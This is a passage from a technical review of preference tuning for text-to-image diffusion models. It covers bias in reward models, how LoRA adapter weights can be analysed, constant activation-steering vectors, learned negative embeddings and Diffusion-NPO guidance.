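| HPDv2 | Annotators | 76.8% | 65.1% |
| ImageReward | Annotators | 57.4% | 57.1% |
| Pick-a-Pic | Users | 56.8% | 60.8% |

In HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3, the image that CLIP rates as the better match loses slightly more often than it wins. Pick-a-Pic, where people chose between images for their own prompts, is the only dataset where CLIP predicts the choices better than the aesthetics predictor does. Similarly, in the choice test, the two reward models trained on users' choices, PickScore and HPS, were more accurate than the four trained wholly or mostly on annotators' choices. The six models also differ in size and age, so this result doesn't prove that it matters who made the choices, but there is a plausible reason why it would. Someone who asked for a faded snapshot will notice if it isn't faded, while an annotator who sees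 the prompt for ten seconds may just pick the nicer picture.

The instructions given to annotators encourage a preference for one look. HPDv2's annotators had to rank image quality above fit to the prompt, according to Abdel Magid and colleagues. HPDv3's annotators are told to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics, not only how well the image matches the text. ImageReward's annotators, by contrast, had to judge fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and ImageReward had the weakest preference for attractive faces.

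Mannering and colleagues tested the effect of instruction wording on 47 people, who ranked sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated. Two faces in each set were real photographs. People tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other, whether the instructions asked about image quality (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger when the instructions asked about aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the ranking may have influenced the rating. Still, the experiment suggests that annotators pass on a preference for attractive faces even when the instructions ask for something else.

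*HPSv3* then filters for agreement. To qualify, annotators had to match the answers set by 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, and the paper gives a threshold of 90% agreement. Of the newly annotated pairs, training used only those with a confidence score of at least 0.95. The paper treats high agreement as a sign of reliable data. Filtering for agreement does remove careless answers, but it also removes pairs on which careful people disagree.

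Suppose 97% of people prefer the sharper of two ordinary dog pictures, while 70% prefer the faded version of a snapshot that the prompt describes as faded. With nine annotators, 90% agreement requires all nine to agree. The dog pair passes with probability $0.97^9 \approx 0.76$, and the snapshot pair with probability $0.7^9 \approx 0.04$. The filter keeps about 19 times as large a share of pairs like the dogs as of pairs like the snapshots, although a clear majority wanted the faded snapshot. The surviving pairs mostly show differences that nearly everyone judges the same way, and these are likely to be the differences that matter least to the prompt. Guo and colleagues likewise criticise HPSv3 for limiting variety of style by relying on expert ratings and realism.

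Even unfiltered choices could mislead, because annotators judge pairs of images rather than whole collections. When two pictures are side by side, the brighter and more detailed one tends to make the other look dull, and many people pick it. The same people might dislike a gallery in which every picture was that bright and detailed. A vivid picture is appealing partly because others are quieter, but each comparison records only which of two pictures was preferred. A reward model can therefore predict every choice correctly and still lead to a set of images that nobody would have chosen. More comparisons of the same kind would not fix this, so annotators would have to compare whole sets of images for varied prompts.

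### Is a majority taste a fault?

One reply is that a developer has to choose some default look, and the one most people prefer is reasonable. Someone who types "a dog" hasn't said what lighting or sharpness they want. If 80% of users like polished pictures of dogs, a generator that makes them will disappoint fewer people than one that picks a style at random.

This is a good defence of what a generator does when the prompt leaves the style open. Guo and colleagues accept that an average preference exists, but object when it overrides an explicit request. A user can, by definition, change a default, and the choice test, the emotion test and the "unattractive" prompt all include a request to do so. The defence therefore does not cover HPSv3's errors in those tests. Nano Banana's results also show that a generator can have a popular default and still comply with such requests.

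The reply is stronger for faces scored with an empty caption, because there are no instructions for a preference for attractive faces to override. Still, Mannering and colleagues argue that this default could spread a narrow standard of beauty, and they cite research linking idealised faces in the media to body dissatisfaction.

### From the reward to the generator

A generator tuned on a biased reward model may learn more than the bias, because most of these reward models still respond to the prompt to some degree and tuning could pass that on too. Results for two generators in the opposite-style tests suggest that it does. SD3.5M-PickScore, tuned on a reward model that was right in 85% of the pairs, followed requests for flaws almost as well as its base model. DanceFlux, tuned mainly on HPSv2.1, which was right in 57%, did much worse than its base model. Yet both moved about equally far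 toward the preferred look on those requests. A reward model that responds better to the prompt may thus preserve the generator's ability to follow requests without preventing the shift toward polish. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two generators also differ in base model and training setup.

Whether a reward model's bias helps or harms the pictures also depends on the generator. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) tuned models for inpainting, which means filling in a missing part of a picture. With HPSv2 as the reward, BrushNet produced excessively bright light, too much detail and unnaturally vivid colours. The paper attributes this to BrushNet's already vibrant style, and finds that HPSv2 suited FLUX.1 Fill, whose pictures start out plain.

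Even an unbiased reward would not guarantee a generator that responds to each prompt, since training may first pick up what most prompts have in common. Researchers could test whether reward bias or the learning process matters more by tuning a generator on an artificial reward that depends on the prompt in a precisely known way. For example, the reward could add a point for saturated colour on ordinary prompts and subtract a point for it when the prompt asks for muted colour. If the generator still produces saturated pictures for the muted prompts after long training, the learning process is at fault. If it keeps those pictures muted, bias in existing reward models is the more likely cause of the global shift.

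## What the weights of a LoRA adapter show

A reward model's scores show the goal of tuning but not what the generator learns. A LoRA adapter's matrices contain everything that tuning adds to the base model, so researchers can use them to check whether the addition itself depends on the prompt.

### Which inputs an adapter responds to

If a layer's input is $h$, the adapter adds $BAh$ to its output. The singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts, makes it easier to see which inputs get a large response:

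$$BA = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^\top$$

The right singular vectors $v_j$ are perpendicular directions in the space of inputs. Each part of the sum measures how much of $v_j$ the input contains, multiplies that by the strength $\sigma_j$, and adds the result to the output along the direction $u_j$. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, accordingly write the size of the response as

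$$\lVert BAh\rVert^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \sigma_j^2\,(v_j^\top h)^2$$

If an input is perpendicular to every $v_j$, the adapter doesn't change the layer's output for it. In a layer with 1,000 input coordinates, a rank-32 adapter affects the output along at most 32 perpendicular input directions and has no effect along the remaining directions, of which there are at least 968.

The meaning of these directions depends on the layer. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the prompt reaches the denoising network through cross-attention. Each location in the image produces a query, and each text token (a word or part of one) produces a key and a value. The better a query matches a token's key, the more that token's value contributes at that location. The keys and values depend only on the text, so one can compute, without generating an image, how an adapter on those layers responds to a prompt. The queries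 depend on image features, which change with the starting noise and the denoising step. An adapter on a query layer therefore responds to the partly denoised image, and the prompt affects its response only by changing that image.

An adapter can make the same change for every prompt even if its only input is text. CLIP's text encoder processes a prompt from left to right, so the start marker gets the same vector in every prompt. If an adapter's main input direction matches that vector, the adapter changes the marker's key or value in the same way for every prompt, including the empty one.

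### A measure of prompt independence

Let $\Delta(c)$ be the adapter's response to prompt $c$ at one layer and denoising step, averaged over tokens and several starting noises. (Without the average over noises, random differences between pictures would look like dependence on the prompt.) A simple measure of prompt independence is the squared size of the mean response over prompts, divided by the mean squared size:

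$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_c\,\Delta(c)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_c\,\lVert \Delta(c)\rVert^2}$$

If every prompt gets the same response, $\rho$ is 1. If the responses cancel out across prompts, it is 0.

Low rank does not guarantee a high $\rho$. Suppose two prompts produce the inputs (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), and four rank-one adapters each add some multiple of the same unit vector $b$.

| What the adapter reads | Response to (1, 0.2) | Response to (1, −0.2) | $\rho$ |
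|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | $b$ | $b$ | 1 |
| Second coordinate | $0.2b$ | $-0.2b$ | 0 |
| First plus five times the second | $2b$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| First plus the second | $1.2b$ | $0.8b$ | 0.96 |

The first adapter changes the output in the same way for both prompts, while the second changes it in opposite directions. The third changes the output for only one prompt, as an adapter for portraits might.

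The fourth adapter gives both coordinates equal weight but scores 0.96 because the two inputs are similar. Inputs for different prompts may also be similar in real networks, so a high $\rho$ means little without comparing it to the scores of random adapters of the same size. The measure also covers only one layer, and later layers can turn the same response into different changes in the image.

Some evidence from language models suggests that adapters often add vectors in much the same direction whatever the input. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compares the vectors that adapters added on 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all pairs had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1. But the vectors' sign and length could still vary with the text, and the first two adapters in the table would both give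 this result.

Training on a narrow set of texts can also bias a model's activations on unrelated texts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds such a bias in the first few tokens of random text. Adding this bias to the model's activations produced writing similar to the training data, and mixing ordinary text into the training set mostly removed it. The generators tuned on 45 animal names may have developed a similar bias.

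Reinforcement learning may concentrate an adapter in fewer directions. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight language models on maths problems and tracked each adapter's effective rank, which is low when a few singular values dominate. Effective rank fell at every learning rate with reinforcement learning, but rose at moderate learning rates with supervised training. The contrast appeared only when training subtracted the average reward for a problem's answers from the reward for each answer. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO make a similar subtraction, so image adapters trained with them may be concentrated too, though the table shows that this would not make their effect global.

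### Adapters for a chosen style or subject

More is known about the weights of adapters that learn a particular style or subject from example images. In *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson (2024) trained adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on works by 63 artists, using ten images per adapter and captions that did not identify the artist. They joined each adapter's $A$ and $B$ matrices into a single vector of about six million numbers, then reduced these vectors to a few principal components.

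Adapters trained on the same artist clustered together. On the adjusted Rand index, where 100% is perfect grouping and 0% is chance, new adapters scored 95.6%, compared with 82.2% for CLIP features of the artworks. The 95.6% score depended on rescaling and shifting the components, because new adapters drifted away from the ones used to find them. Without this correction, the score was 16.7%. Weights therefore contain a lot of information about style, but comparing adapters directly can be misleading. Two adapters can also have very different $A$ and $B$ matrices but the same product $BA$.

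*SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) generates about 5,000 images from one prompt, finds the main directions in which the images' CLIP vectors vary, and trains a separate adapter to move images along each direction. For the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist", it trained 64 adapters. Switching on three at random gave a range of styles closer to that of a hand-made list of artists than prompts with style names written by language models did. The training aims for a consistent change across starting noises and prompts, so a low-rank adapter can evidently come close to a global style shift.

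One could also test a preference adapter by applying the formula for $\rho$ to changes in its images instead of to a layer's responses. For each prompt, the change would be the difference the adapter makes to the images' average CLIP vector. The result would measure how similar the changes in the finished images are across prompts, which is closer to what a global style shift means.

Qiu and colleagues show that an adapter's leading input directions can reveal what it learned. They search for prompts that match the top two right singular vectors at layers that take text input. They then generate images for the most promising prompts with and without the adapter, and select a prompt for which the adapter's images are consistent and differ from the base model's. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters for real people, invented people and anime characters, the resulting images averaged a cosine distance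 of 0.114 from the target in CLIP's space, compared with 0.334 for random directions and 0.398 for the two weakest directions.

The method was less accurate for styles, with distances of 0.264 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.249 on SDXL. For a watercolour adapter, the prompt it found included "watercolour" but also several forests and landscapes. The larger distance may be partly because pictures in one style can have very different subjects. A preference adapter may be harder still to identify this way, since its training prompts need not have any words in common.

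An adapter can also change things unrelated to its purpose. *DriftScope* (2026) studies models that had learned a new concept or had an unwanted one removed. In models that still worked well, standard measures of image quality barely changed, but a classifier's accuracy on pictures of some unrelated objects fell by up to 18.9 percentage points. An average over many prompts, such as $\rho$, could hide such changes.

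### Scaling and combining adapters

When Clark and colleagues raised the multiplier on their DRaFT adapters from 0 to 1, images moved smoothly from the base model's look to the tuned model's. They found that scaling an adapter down reduced overfitting to the reward more effectively than stopping training early or penalising distance from the base model.

Smooth scaling is compatible with both a global style shift and a prompt-conditional preference, because the multiplier changes the adapter's response to every input by the same factor. This also makes scaling a crude way to correct a global look, since turning the adapter down to make pencil sketches rougher also makes ordinary pictures less polished.

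Scaling an adapter does not always change the image smoothly. *SteeringDiffusion* (2026) scales a style-transfer adapter and finds a sharp loss of content between multipliers of 0.75 and 1. At 1.5, the style effect no longer grows steadily with the multiplier.

Jena and colleagues explain scaling as a form of weight regularisation, a penalty for moving weights away from their starting values. Let $\theta_0$ be the base weights and $\theta^*$ the tuned weights, and suppose $\theta^*$ minimises the negative reward. Near that minimum, the loss grows roughly as $(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\theta-\theta^*)$, where $H$ describes how steeply it curves in each direction. Adding the penalty $\lambda(\theta-\theta_0)^\top H(\theta-\theta_0)$ moves the minimum to

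$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}(\theta^* - \theta_0)$$

Halving an adapter's strength is therefore equivalent to adding a penalty with $\lambda = 1$. The equivalence holds only if tuning has reached a minimum and the approximation remains accurate back to the base weights. Many tuning runs stop before the reward peaks, so they do not meet the first condition.

Adjusting an adapter's scale requires no further training, while Jena and colleagues needed a separate run of 32 GPU-hours for each strength of the Kullback-Leibler penalty. But scaling weakens the adapter equally at every denoising step. Jena and colleagues found that early steps determine which possible picture emerges and late steps add fine detail, so protecting variety requires staying close to the base model mainly in the early steps.

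Their own method, Annealed Importance Guidance, starts with predictions close to the base model's and moves toward the tuned model's as the image takes shape. They compared it with scaling and the penalty on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, each tuned with PickScore and with HPSv2. It gave better combinations of reward and diversity, and human raters also found that it improved variety. But it does not address unwanted polish in sketches, because it changes the adapter's influence by step and not by prompt.

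Clark and colleagues had already found that an adapter's effect depends on when it is active during sampling. They trained an adapter by backpropagating the reward through only the last denoising step, then switched it on for the last 50, 30, 10 or 2 steps of sampling. The images changed with the starting point, so the adapter was also affecting steps that had not contributed to its training signal. When they instead switched it off partway through, they found that using it early was important too. The tuned look thus carried over to other denoising steps much as it did to other prompts.

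Combining adapters trained on PickScore and HPSv2 produced images that blended the two looks, with more detail and stronger colours than the base model's images. The weights on the two adapters controlled the balance between them.

The method of combining matters. Averaging the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, then multiplying, gives

$$\tfrac14\,(B_1A_1 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1 + B_2A_2)$$

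The middle terms pair one adapter's input directions with the other's output directions. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids these terms when merging adapters from two separate runs by joining the matrices so that their product is exactly the average of the two updates.

Two adapters can combine well even when one has to respond to what the prompt requests, so a successful merge is not evidence that either adapter has the same effect on every image. *MapReduce LoRA* (2025) merges adapters for SD3.5M, including one tuned on PickScore and one tuned on GenEval. The PickScore adapter alone raised the GenEval score from 0.68 to 0.76. A mix of 70% PickScore adapter and 30% GenEval adapter raised it to 0.83 and kept 72% of the gain in PickScore.

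### Replacing the adapter with constant vectors

One study, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, does separate prompt-independent changes from prompt-dependent ones. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the gains of generators that others had tuned with reinforcement learning, using only changes that didn't depend on the prompt. They froze the base model and added constant vectors to the outputs of its blocks, the repeated groups of layers that make up the network. The vectors could differ by block, between early and late denoising steps and, where the model uses classifier-free guidance, between predictions with and without the prompt. SD3.5M also had separate vectors for text and image tokens. Otherwise, the same vectors applied to every prompt, token and starting noise. For SD3.5M, they contain 0.29 million numbers in total, compared with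 18.8 million in the adapter they replace.

The first method for choosing the vectors used the average difference between the tuned and base models' block outputs. The second fitted the vectors so that the base model's predictions matched the tuned model's on the same noisy images, without using the reward. The table shows the share of the tuned model's reward gain that each method recovered on test prompts. "OCR" is a reward for writing the text that a prompt asks for.

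| Generator | Reward | Average difference | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5M | PickScore | 61% | 91% |
| SD3.5M, no penalty | PickScore | 71% | 95% |
| Flux Dev | PickScore | 65% | 90% |
| Flux Dev, all weights tuned | HPSv2.1 | 79% | 96% |
| SD3.5M | OCR | 22% | 94% |
| SD3.5M | GenEval | 12% | 96% |

The fitted vectors recovered at least 90% of the gain in every case. Meral and colleagues also trained vectors from scratch with Flow-GRPO, leaving the rest of SD3.5M frozen. These vectors achieved 103.6% of the original gain for PickScore and 104.6% for OCR. In a study with 25 raters, the raters preferred images made with the PickScore vectors to the base model's images in 62% of comparisons, and to the fully tuned model's images in 52%, which is consistent with chance.

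The same change inside the network can have very different effects on the images, depending on the prompt. In the OCR experiment, adding a constant vector helped the base model write the words that each prompt requested, although such a vector cannot specify which words to write. The GenEval vectors also worked on prompts that the base model usually failed, recovering 97.7% of the tuned model's gain on them. The results above therefore do not show that preference tuning is almost entirely a global style shift.

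The results suggest that preference tuning adds few new rules about which look suits which kind of prompt. If the tuned images do suit their prompts better, most of the knowledge behind that probably comes from the base model. For example, a vector might push toward "well photographed", and the base model would supply different lighting for a portrait and a street scene. The images would then show a prompt-conditional preference, even though the base model already had the part that depends on the prompt.

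The average differences recovered 61% to 79% of the gain for preference rewards, compared with 22% for OCR and 12% for GenEval. Averaging can miss a constant change that works, so this gap does not by itself show that preference tuning makes more uniform changes. For OCR, the part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to the average difference kept 96% of their gain. For PickScore, the average pointed in nearly the right direction but was too weak. The gap therefore partly reflects how closely the useful constant aligns with the average difference. These percentages also measure recovered reward, not $\rho$.

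Meral and colleagues fitted a single colour and tone adjustment to make the base model's images resemble the tuned model's, and it recovered only 8% of the PickScore gain. Adding a fixed phrase to every prompt achieved less than 30% of what the constant vectors did. These tests rule out two simple kinds of global style shift, but not one that adds detail or cleaner lighting to every image.

They did not test prompts that ask for the opposite style, which would help show whether the shared change inside the network also produces a global style shift in the images. Guo and colleagues had found that SD3.5M tuned on PickScore made more polished pictures even when the prompt asked for flaws. If the constant vectors do the same, the style shift is global, at least for polish.

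Meral and colleagues also tested whether changes that depend on the input would do better than constant vectors with the same number of parameters. On most of the tuned generators, a LoRA adapter as small as the set of vectors had no detectable advantage, and on one video generator it did worse. It did better on adapters that taught the model to draw a particular person or object from example images. For six fictional people, constant vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, and the small adapter recovered more. Constant vectors are therefore not enough for everything a model might learn. Meral and colleagues propose that they may work well for reinforcement learning because it mostly strengthens abilities the base model already has.

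### How the prompt changes the effect of a constant vector

In SD3.5M, image tokens attend to both text tokens and other image tokens. Suppose a token in the image gives a share $m$ of its attention to the text, and tuning adds the same vector $\delta$ to every text key. With $q$ as the image token's query and $d$ as the length of the vectors, its new share $m'$ satisfies

$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = \frac{m}{1-m}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q^\top\delta}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

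The shift $\delta$ is constant, but the query depends on the prompt and the picture so far. If two image tokens each give half their attention to the text, and the term in brackets is 0.7 for one and −0.7 for the other, their shares become 67% and 33%. One location in the picture now follows the text more closely and the other less. (The real model normalises its keys, so the shift is not exactly equal for every token.)

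When Meral and colleagues made image tokens attend to the text keys and values of the unmodified base model, the constant vectors kept only 10.5% of their PickScore gain and 20.5% of their OCR gain. The tuned models kept 24.5% and 26.4%. For both the vectors and the tuned models, most of the gain therefore came through changes to the text keys and values.

Classifier-free guidance also affects the result. Vectors used only for the prediction with the prompt recovered more of the gain than the full set did. The full set's vectors for the empty prompt lowered both rewards when used alone. This is because guidance multiplies a change in the prediction with the prompt by $\gamma$ and a change in the empty-prompt prediction by $1-\gamma$, which is negative at normal strengths. The two sets of vectors point in similar directions, so their effects partly cancel. Tuning on PickScore also reduced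 the variety of images for an empty prompt to 85% of the base model's, so it changed the model's output even without a prompt.

All the tuned generators in the study were trained with policy-gradient reinforcement learning, so the findings may not apply to Diffusion-DPO or to reward backpropagation methods such as DRaFT. They may also apply less well to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, where image locations in the cross-attention layers attend only to text tokens. In such a layer, adding the same vector to every key has no effect, and adding the same vector to every value changes every image location equally. Later layers could still make the effect depend on the prompt, but a constant vector could not shift attention between text and image the way it does in SD3.5M.

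## Moving adapters and embeddings to other prompts and checkpoints

Meral and colleagues measured how much of a tuned generator's gain they could reproduce with changes that were the same for every prompt. Researchers can extend that test with transplants, in which they use an adapter or embedding with prompts or a checkpoint that had no part in its training. If it still works, its effect can't depend on the details of its original setting. The effect may still depend on the prompt, and some transplants provide better evidence about that than others.

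### One negative embedding for every prompt

Stable Diffusion users often replace the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance with a negative prompt, such as "low resolution, distorted", to steer sampling away from such images. Finding a good negative prompt takes trial and error. ReNeg (Li et al.) instead learns a negative embedding, which replaces the empty prompt's text vectors and need not correspond to any words.

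Training starts from the embedding of the empty prompt, and all of Stable Diffusion 1.5 stays frozen. The generator makes images with guidance for prompts from a set of 10,000, and HPSv2.1 scores the images. Backpropagation then adjusts only the embedding. After 4,000 updates, the result is a single embedding for use with every prompt.

The guidance formula shows why this is such a clean case. Guidance multiplies the empty-prompt prediction by $1-\gamma$, so replacing the empty prompt $\varnothing$ with the negative embedding $n$ adds

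$$(1-\gamma)\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,n) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The prompt $c$ does not appear in this term, so it can affect the term only through $x_t$. Li and colleagues use $\gamma = 7.5$, which makes the factor in front −6.5. At the first sampling step, $x_t$ is pure noise, so with the same noise the added term is identical for "a dog" and "a rough pencil sketch of a dog". At later steps, the two partly denoised images differ, so the term can differ too.

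The idealised formula for guidance leads to a stronger conclusion. With the empty prompt, guidance imitates sampling from $p(x|c)^{\gamma}\,p(x)^{1-\gamma}$. With $n$ in its place, $p(x)$ becomes $p(x|n)$, and the log-probability of each image changes by

$$(\gamma-1)\log\frac{p(x)}{p(x|n)}$$

plus a constant for each prompt. This depends only on the image, so it has the exact form of a global style shift, with nothing left over for a conditional preference. Real sampling follows the idealised formula only roughly, but ReNeg is as close to a pure global shift as any method in this literature.

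Li and colleagues used the embedding as an ordinary prompt to see what it represents. The resulting images had muted colours and little recognisable content. Guidance moves away from such images, which should help most prompts but could hurt one that asks for muted colours. Li and colleagues did not test prompts that ask for a style the guidance moves away from, but they note that avoiding "cartoonish" may help a prompt for a photograph, while a prompt for a cartoon may call for avoiding "realism".

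### How much a separate embedding for each prompt adds

For this reason, they also refine the embedding separately for each prompt, starting from the shared one. The table compares HPSv2.1 scores on the four categories of the HPDv2 benchmark. The last column gives the shared embedding's gain over the empty prompt as a share of the gain from per-prompt embeddings.

| Category | Empty prompt | Handwritten negative prompt | Shared embedding | Per-prompt embedding | Share of gain |
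|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animation | 25.92 | 27.29 | 31.37 | 32.21 | 87% |
| Concept art | 24.66 | 26.33 | 31.67 | 32.52 | 89% |
| Painting | 24.65 | 26.39 | 32.00 | 32.83 | 90% |
| Photo | 25.62 | 27.01 | 29.27 | 30.00 | 83% |

The shared embedding also scored higher in every category than the generators Li and colleagues compared it with, including *TextCraftor*'s and one tuned with Diffusion-DPO. A generator can therefore score high on HPSv2.1 with very little information about which look suits which prompt.

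Photos gained least from the shared embedding, about half as much as paintings. The handwritten negative prompt helped photos as much as it helped animation, so photos don't seem harder to improve in general. A more likely reason for the smaller gain is that the embedding learned the colourful, less photographic look that HPSv2.1 tends to favour.

The shares of 83% to 90% probably understate how much could be gained by adapting to the prompt. The per-prompt stage ran for at most 10 updates and stopped early if the score failed to improve three times in a row, whereas the shared embedding had 4,000 updates. More training might have widened the gap. Li and colleagues also trained on the same score they used to measure these shares, and if a reward model strongly favors one look, adapting to each prompt will raise its score very little. However, the result was similar for PickScore, which they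 did not train on. On Parti-Prompts, it rose from 18.40 to 19.90 with the shared embedding and to 19.97 with per-prompt embeddings.

Even the small extra gain from the per-prompt stage may not be specific to each prompt. It was 0.84, 0.85, 0.83 and 0.73 points in the four categories, about what one would expect if ten more updates pushed every image a little further toward the same look. However, Li and colleagues do report better details and a closer match to the text. Using the embedding refined for one prompt with a different prompt would test this. If the score stayed the same, the extra gain would not depend on the prompt.

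### The same embedding in other generators

An embedding like this is easy to move because any generator with the same text encoder can accept it as input. Li and colleagues report results for the video generators VideoCrafter2 and ZeroScope, and for ControlNet, which lets a user control an image's layout with an input such as a sketch of a pose.

| Generator | Measure | No negative prompt | Handwritten negative prompt | ReNeg |
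|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlNet | HPSv2.1 | 26.83 | 27.60 | 30.79 |
| ControlNet | Aesthetic score | 5.54 | 5.54 | 5.95 |
| ControlNet | PickScore | 19.49 | 19.54 | 19.52 |
| VideoCrafter2 | Aesthetic quality | 58.0 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| ZeroScope | Aesthetic quality | 49.9 | 53.1 | 58.7 |

With ControlNet, the HPSv2.1 score rose by about 4 points, which is within the range of gains on Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself, so the look that scores well on HPSv2.1 carried over. PickScore barely changed, although it had risen by 1.5 points on Parti-Prompts.

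Among the video generators, the embedding raised aesthetic quality by 8.8 points in ZeroScope and 0.6 in VideoCrafter2, and both ended at almost the same level. VideoCrafter2 already scored well, so it may have had little room to improve. ZeroScope gained more, but its scores for smooth motion and absence of flicker each fell by about a point.

### Training the negative side of guidance

ReNeg changes the text input for the negative prediction in guidance, whereas *Diffusion-NPO* (Wang, Shui and colleagues, 2025) changes the weights used for that prediction. Wang and colleagues argue that the positive and negative predictions, which normally come from the same weights, need opposite training. They therefore train an additional weight offset toward the images people reject, by swapping the winner and loser in every preference pair or by reversing the reward.

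Let $\theta$ be the base weights, $\eta$ the offset from ordinary preference tuning and $\delta$ the offset from the reversed version. The sampler uses $\theta + \eta$ for the prediction with the prompt. For the prediction without it, the weights are

$$\theta_{\text{neg}} = \theta + \alpha\eta + \beta\delta$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are between 0 and 1.

The negative side includes some of $\eta$, the offset toward good images, to keep the two sets of weights similar enough for their difference to be useful. Guidance exaggerates every difference between the two predictions, including random ones. If the predictions were independent noise with variance 1, the guided prediction would have variance $\gamma^2 + (\gamma-1)^2$, or 98.5 at $\gamma = 7.5$.

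A preliminary experiment shows that the method can work even without $\delta$. Wang and colleagues used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned with Diffusion-DPO for the prediction with the prompt. On the negative side, they merged 60% of its weights with 40% of the original ones:

$$0.6(\theta+\eta) + 0.4\,\theta = \theta + 0.6\eta = (\theta+\eta) - 0.4\eta$$

This is the tuned model with two fifths of its preference tuning removed. The images scored better than when the fully tuned model made both predictions.

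The guidance formula suggests why. Suppose $\eta$ shifts both predictions by the same vector $d$, as a global style shift might, and that the effect is proportional to the offset. The guided prediction then moves by

$$\big[\gamma + (1-\gamma)\alpha\big]\,d$$

When both sides use the fully tuned weights, $\alpha = 1$ and most of the shift cancels, so the guided prediction moves by $d$. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 7.5$, it moves by $3.6d$. The merge therefore makes a shared look more than three times as strong at each step without further training. At least part of Diffusion-NPO's benefit may come from amplifying a global shift this way.

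Wang and colleagues argue that their method does more than strengthen ordinary tuning. When they trained Diffusion-DPO for up to ten times as long, its PickScore peaked at 21.19, compared with 21.47 for ordinary training plus $\delta$. They also note that $\delta$ can have a component perpendicular to $\eta$, which rescaling $\eta$ cannot reproduce. But both predictions still use the same weights after longer training, so the cancellation remains, and the comparison with longer training does not show how much of the gain comes from removing it.

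Another of their experiments tests more directly whether $\delta$ depends on prompts. They shuffled the prompts among the training pairs, so that most pairs had a description of some other picture. PickScore fell only from 21.58 to 21.55 and HPSv2 from 27.60 to 27.52, compared with 21.12 and 27.19 for Diffusion-DPO alone. Training on mismatched prompts therefore kept about 93% of the PickScore gain and 80% of the HPSv2 gain, whereas it should have removed most of both if $\delta$ captured what people dislike in an image for a particular prompt.

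This is good evidence that the negative side of guidance needs little more than general information about what makes a picture bad. It is weaker evidence about preference tuning as a whole, because the negative side receives the empty prompt or a fixed negative one during sampling, so it could make little use of anything $\delta$ had learned about particular prompts.

The offset also works in DreamShaper, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that its developers tuned on high-quality images. Here $\eta$ is the difference between DreamShaper's weights and the original weights.

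| Generator | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.75 | 26.84 | 0.11 | 5.54 |
| With Diffusion-NPO | 21.26 | 27.36 | 0.20 | 5.67 |
| DreamShaper | 21.96 | 27.97 | 0.71 | 6.09 |
| With Diffusion-NPO, $\alpha = 1$ | 22.38 | 28.31 | 0.74 | 6.17 |
| With Diffusion-NPO, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 22.46 | 28.08 | 0.66 | 6.50 |

With $\alpha = 1$, all four scores rose. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.6 also strengthened DreamShaper's own look. The aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt, then rose much further, but ImageReward, whose annotators had to judge fit to the prompt, fell below its starting value. One would expect this result from making a global style too strong.

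Diffusion-NPO also transferred between subjects. Wang and colleagues trained offsets for VideoCrafter2 on prompts about animals and tested them on prompts about people. Compared with ordinary preference tuning alone, the version trained with HPSv2 and the aesthetics predictor raised HPSv2 scores by 0.3 points on new animal prompts and by 1.0 on prompts about people. If the offsets had learned something specific to animals, the gain would have been larger on the animal prompts.

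### A tuned model as a guidance signal

In these methods, the added term never receives the user's prompt. Jiang and colleagues add one that does. Their method, preference-guided diffusion or PGD, runs a preference-tuned model next to its base model and exaggerates the difference between their predictions:

$$\epsilon_{\text{base}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{tuned}} - \epsilon_{\text{base}})$$

The formula has the same shape as classifier-free guidance, with the preference data in the role of the prompt. Because $w$ can be well above 1, a lightly tuned model is enough, and light tuning reduces overfitting. A contrastive version, cPGD, trains two copies of the base model with the ordinary denoising loss, one on preferred images and the other on rejected ones. It then adds the difference between them to a recipient's prediction:

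$$\epsilon_{\text{recipient}}(x_t,t,c) + w\,\big[\epsilon_{+}(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{-}(x_t,t,c)\big]$$

All three models receive the prompt $c$, so the added term could carry a prompt-conditional preference.

Jiang and colleagues used the cPGD pair they trained from SDXL to guide plain SDXL and three versions that others had already tuned on preferences. They report how often each generator's image scored higher than plain SDXL's for the same prompt. This report averages those rates over six scores and two prompt sets.

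| Recipient | Alone | With cPGD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SDXL | 50.0% | 70.8% | +20.8 |
| Tuned with MaPO | 60.8% | 71.9% | +11.1 |
| Tuned with Diffusion-DPO | 65.2% | 71.2% | +6.0 |
| Tuned with SPO | 76.9% | 82.2% | +5.3 |

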